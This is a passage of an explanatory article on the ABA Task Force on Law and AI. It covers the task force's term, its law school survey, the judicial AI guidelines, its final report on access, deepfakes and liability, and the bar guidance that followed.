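The launch announcement, as Legal News carried it, listed the task force's subjects but does not appear to have set a term. A month later the ABA Journal described work that would run through the next year, and Thomson told the magazine what she expected to post online "during the course of the year." Darrell Mottley's law firm announced his seat on the Advisory Council as a one-year appointment. A single year would also have matched Smith's term as president.

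In the Year 1 report of August 2024, the American Bar Association called the work a "comprehensive, year-long exploration" and announced that the task force would continue in 2024–25. It explained that AI was changing quickly and that NIST had released new guidance while the task force was still finishing the report. The review of terms of service was also incomplete, and the courts group was planning webinars on judges' standing orders, deepfake evidence, and courts that were testing generative AI in a closed environment.

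The two-year description comes from accounts of the final report. LawNext, which carries the LawSites blog, wrote that the ABA had convened the task force as a two-year project, while So referred more cautiously to its "two-year work," which is true whatever the original plan was. No known document from the launch mentions two years. The task force therefore served two years, although the early documents mention one. The ABA must have decided on the extension by the summer of 2024, since it titled the first report "Year 1." The second year fell under Smith's successor, William Bay.

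### What it produced in the first year

The Year 1 report lists 20 programs and events between the Denver meeting of August 2023 and the Chicago meeting of August 2024. About a dozen were webinars in the task force's series "Moving With Change: AI and the Law." In January 2024, for example, lawyers from three large firms described how they were bringing AI into their practices. The same month, Grimm, Grossman and Hany Farid, another professor, explained how people make deepfakes and how hard it is to identify them. They also covered C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a digital file came from.

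Other organizations ran some of the 20 events. The task force co-sponsored a few of them, and its members were guests at others. In May 2024, ten members spoke at the RSA Conference, a large security conference in San Francisco.

On August 1, 2024, the Section of Science & Technology Law unveiled *Artificial Intelligence: Legal Issues, Policy, and Practical Strategies*, a book it produced with the task force. The book has more than 40 contributors, and Thomson and Cwik were two of its three editors. The task force based part of the governance chapter in its Year 1 report on a chapter Cwik co-wrote for the book.

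The task force also commented on a draft of the G7 bar associations' statement on AI, according to the Year 1 report. Leaders of those associations had met in Paris on October 30, 2023, and concluded that generative AI could profoundly change the legal profession and access to legal services. Smith signed the final version on March 21, 2024.

The briefing for Congress took place on May 23, 2024, according to the American Bar Association's *ABA Panel Briefs Congressional Staff on Artificial Intelligence*. Six experts in AI, cybersecurity, data privacy and national security spoke on Capitol Hill, including Harvey Rishikof, a board member of the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. The center's *The ABA presents a ‘crash course’ panel to Congress on AI* describes the audience as congressional staff and Washington-area lawyers, so the session may have reached few members of Congress. That February,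 the task force had held a separate "crash course" in Louisville for leaders of bar associations.

### The law school survey

In a June 24 press release, the American Bar Association (2024) reported that 29 law school deans or faculty members had completed the task force's survey between late December 2023 and mid-February 2024. Of the responding schools, 55 percent offered classes dedicated to AI, and 83 percent offered clinics or other practical opportunities for students to learn to use AI tools. Those percentages correspond to 16 and 24 schools. The task force also reported that 85 percent were considering changing their curricula. No whole number out of 29 comes to 85 percent, so some respondents probably skipped that question.

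Reuters reported the result as "More than half of law schools now offer classes on AI." LawNext's *Recent Reports of Law Schools' AI Adoption Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2024) objected that the United States has 197 accredited law schools, so the survey covered about 15 percent of them at most. Even if the 29 responses had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 17 percentage points, and the true share could have been anywhere from 38 to 72 percent. The sample was probably not random, because a dean whose school already teaches AI has more reason to answer the survey.

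If each survey respondent came from a different school, at least 16 American law schools, or 8 percent, had a class on AI by early 2024. The survey can't show what most schools were doing.

Descriptions of the figures changed as people repeated them. In her letter in the Year 1 report, Smith wrote that 55 percent of schools were "increasingly incorporating AI into their curricula," which is not the same as offering a class on it. She said the 83 percent figure covered extracurricular opportunities. The task force used the 2024 survey again in its final report, according to TaxProf Blog's *ABA Task Force on AI and the Legal Profession Year 2 Report* (2025), although the answers were nearly two years old by then.

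Above the Law's *Lessons From The ABA’s Second Report* (2025) then said that 55 percent of all law schools "now" offered AI courses and "another 83%" offered practical experience. The two groups must overlap, since the percentages add up to 138. eDiscovery Today was more careful, giving the number of respondents and noting that it was not large.

### Guidelines for judges

In February 2025, midway through Bay's year, five judges and Maura Grossman published guidelines for judges who use AI. They wrote them as members of the task force's working group on the courts, for a law journal of The Sedona Conference. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) presents the guidelines as the consensus of these six people only, not the view of the ABA or the task force. The task force nevertheless gave the guidelines a prominent place in its final report.

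Judge Scott Schlegel, one of the six, said in the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that judges needed guidelines because they had none, while lawyers had plenty. He said a court can sanction a lawyer who cites a fake case, but when a judge makes the same mistake, "it becomes the law." The article reported that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had withdrawn rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations. A Georgia appeals court had also overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order relied on fake case law.

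The main principle is that only judges hold judicial authority, so a judge remains solely responsible for a decision whatever software helped to prepare it. Several practical rules follow:

- Judges should verify everything an AI tool produces, because as of February 2025 no known generative tool had fully solved the problem of made-up information.
- They should keep confidential material out of a tool unless they are reasonably confident that it will stay confidential.
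- They should watch for "automation bias," the habit of trusting a machine's answer without checking it, and for the temptation to accept an answer because it matches what they already think.
- They should take great care with tools that inform pretrial release or criminal sentences, where it matters a good deal how the developer trained the system and tested it for bias.

Dixon and colleagues also raised a problem that lawyers do not face in the same form. A court is supposed to decide a case on material that both sides have had a chance to answer, but a judge who asks a chatbot about a disputed point may get information or an argument that neither side has seen. Local rules may therefore require the judge to disclose the use of AI.

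Subject to these cautions, the guidelines list 14 acceptable uses, which do not include deciding a case. Judges may use AI to summarize depositions and briefs, build timelines, draft routine administrative orders, proofread opinions, and check whether the parties' filings have misstated the law. They may also use it for legal research if the developer trained the tool on a comprehensive collection of reputable legal sources.

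Judge Allison Goddard, a co-author, told the ABA Journal that in technical cases she asks AI what questions a judge should put to the parties, based on their briefs. This is not one of the 14 uses, and it lets AI influence what the judge thinks is important. It is easier to defend than asking AI for an answer, though, because the lawyers hear the questions and can respond. Schlegel said judges should not use AI for decision-making at all.

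Many judges were already using AI in some form. Judge Samuel Thumma, another of the six, regularly asks audiences at judicial conferences who has knowingly used an AI tool, and he estimates that about half have. This is only a rough indication, because people who come to hear a talk on AI may be more interested in it than most judges.

### The final report

The task force released its 56-page final report on December 15, 2025. LawNext wrote that the debate in the first year had been mostly about whether lawyers should use AI, but was now about how to use and govern it. The task force observed that lawyers had started with fairly safe tasks, such as summaries and first drafts, and that some were moving on to "agentic" systems, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision. According to Law360's *ABA Flags AI Fears* (2025), made-up information and data privacy were still the report's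 main concerns, but the task force considered them manageable because lawyers knew about them.

Some members worried about more gradual changes. Claudia Ray, a partner at Kirkland & Ellis, asked whether junior lawyers who relied on generative AI would become worse at research and drafting. She also asked whether litigation might get more expensive, since a lawyer answering an AI-written brief has to work harder to tell fact from fiction.

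#### Unequal access to AI tools

The task force warned that law firms were dividing into technology "haves" and "have-nots." The haves can pay for professional tools and for staff who know how to run them. The others may fall back on consumer products, which Law360 noted carry more risk to privacy and confidentiality. A small firm that cannot afford a secure tool may therefore work more slowly and protect its clients' information less well.

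Legal aid groups face the same problem. The task force repeated, in nearly the same words, a warning from its first report that subscription costs could make the best tools unaffordable for them. It wanted lawyers to keep raising the issue with developers, and it pointed to two company programs, Thomson Reuters' AI for Justice and Everlaw for Good, meant to provide free or low-cost legal technology to public-interest groups.

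LawNext reported that the task force had found tangible progress on access to justice since its first year, and cited a study by Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim that documented 100 uses of AI in legal aid. The study is useful evidence that legal aid lawyers can use these tools, but weaker evidence of progress between the two reports, because the task force had already cited an earlier version in 2024.

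#### Deepfakes

The task force discussed the risk that someone will offer a deepfake recording in court as real, or that a party will dismiss a real recording as fake. It also discussed whether the existing rules of evidence are adequate for AI-generated material. It cited Chief Justice John Roberts, who used his 2024 year-end report to name disinformation as one of four activities threatening judicial independence, according to eDiscovery Today.

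In Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026), Joe Stephens, a public defender who teaches law at Texas Tech University, took the task force to be suggesting that the present rules may not be enough. If he is right, the task force had become somewhat less confident since its first report, which relayed Grimm and Grossman's view that courts could manage without a higher standard of proof. LawNext reported only that judges were confronting the question of whether the rules were adequate, which is consistent with either reading.

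#### Liability

If a lender buys an AI system that wrongly refuses someone a loan, the fault could lie with the developer, whoever supplied the data, the lender, or the employee who accepted the result. The task force did not propose a rule for dividing the blame. It expected AI to lead to more lawsuits and new liability frameworks, and suggested that many of the questions might be settled incrementally by courts through the common law rather than by comprehensive regulation.

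Under the common law, a judge decides one dispute at a time by comparing it with earlier ones, and later courts build on the result. This suits a technology that changes quickly, because the law can develop from actual harms without legislators having to predict them all. It is also slow, because a court can act only after someone has suffered harm and can afford to sue. Courts in different states may also reach different answers.

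Stephens objected in Bloomberg Government that this "wait-and-see approach could be risky," because the old ideas of fault and intent become harder to apply as AI acts more independently. His argument is stronger for intent than for fault. A fraud claim usually depends on what a person knew, and there may be no such person if an agent produced the false statement on its own. Fault is easier to adapt, since a court can ask whether a company was careless in letting the agent act without supervision.

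The task force may have been predicting more than recommending, since without a comprehensive federal law on AI, many of these disputes were going to reach the courts first anyway. But in Resolution 604 the ABA had also urged Congress and the state legislatures to write accountability into their AI laws. A statute of that kind could give the courts the starting point that Stephens thinks they lack.

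#### Human-level and superhuman AI

Near the end of the report, the task force urged lawyers not to let immediate problems distract them from the longer-term effects of more powerful AI. Several contributors warned that a sudden advance toward human-level or superhuman AI could be catastrophic if governance fell behind the technology.

They were writing as individuals, and LawNext did not report any specific proposal accompanying the warning. The liability discussion is in some tension with the warning, because courts need time to work out the rules case by case, and they would have the least time if AI advanced suddenly.

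### The closure and what followed

The task force's mandate ran to the end of the 2024–25 bar year, in August 2025. Law360 gave that date in December 2025 but wrote about it in the future tense, four months after it had passed. Bay's introduction to the report identifies him as the immediate past president, so the ABA finished at least part of the report after the mandate ended.

Stephens saw the closure as a sign that AI had become an ordinary part of legal work and that the job was now too big for one group. The ABA may have seen it that way too. A simpler explanation is that the task force was a president's project and had already outlasted that president's term.

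The ABA Center for Innovation took over. It had already held its first AI and the Practice of Law Summit in 2024 and joined the task force's 2025 webinar for congressional offices on deepfakes. According to So, the Center would carry out strategic goals based on the task force's findings. In the ABA Journal, the ABA's Governmental Affairs Office described it more modestly as a central resource for AI content, guidance and expertise.

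In 2026, the office still described the Center's role in the future tense and named no new AI guidance from it. The office did expect updated guidance on legal ethics as AI tools developed. The judicial guidelines will also need attention, because Dixon and colleagues asked for regular reviews and the task force no longer exists to organize them.

State and city bars have since taken up AI agents and ethics rules. In August 2026 a New York City Bar committee called for a national AI framework within the ABA's Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. On October 31 the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which include a separate guideline on agentic AI. In *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*,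 Robert (2026) reported on December 3 that the Florida Bar is considering an opinion under which AI agents should never take depositions or negotiate claims. A committee vote was due the following week, with a final vote likely in the spring.
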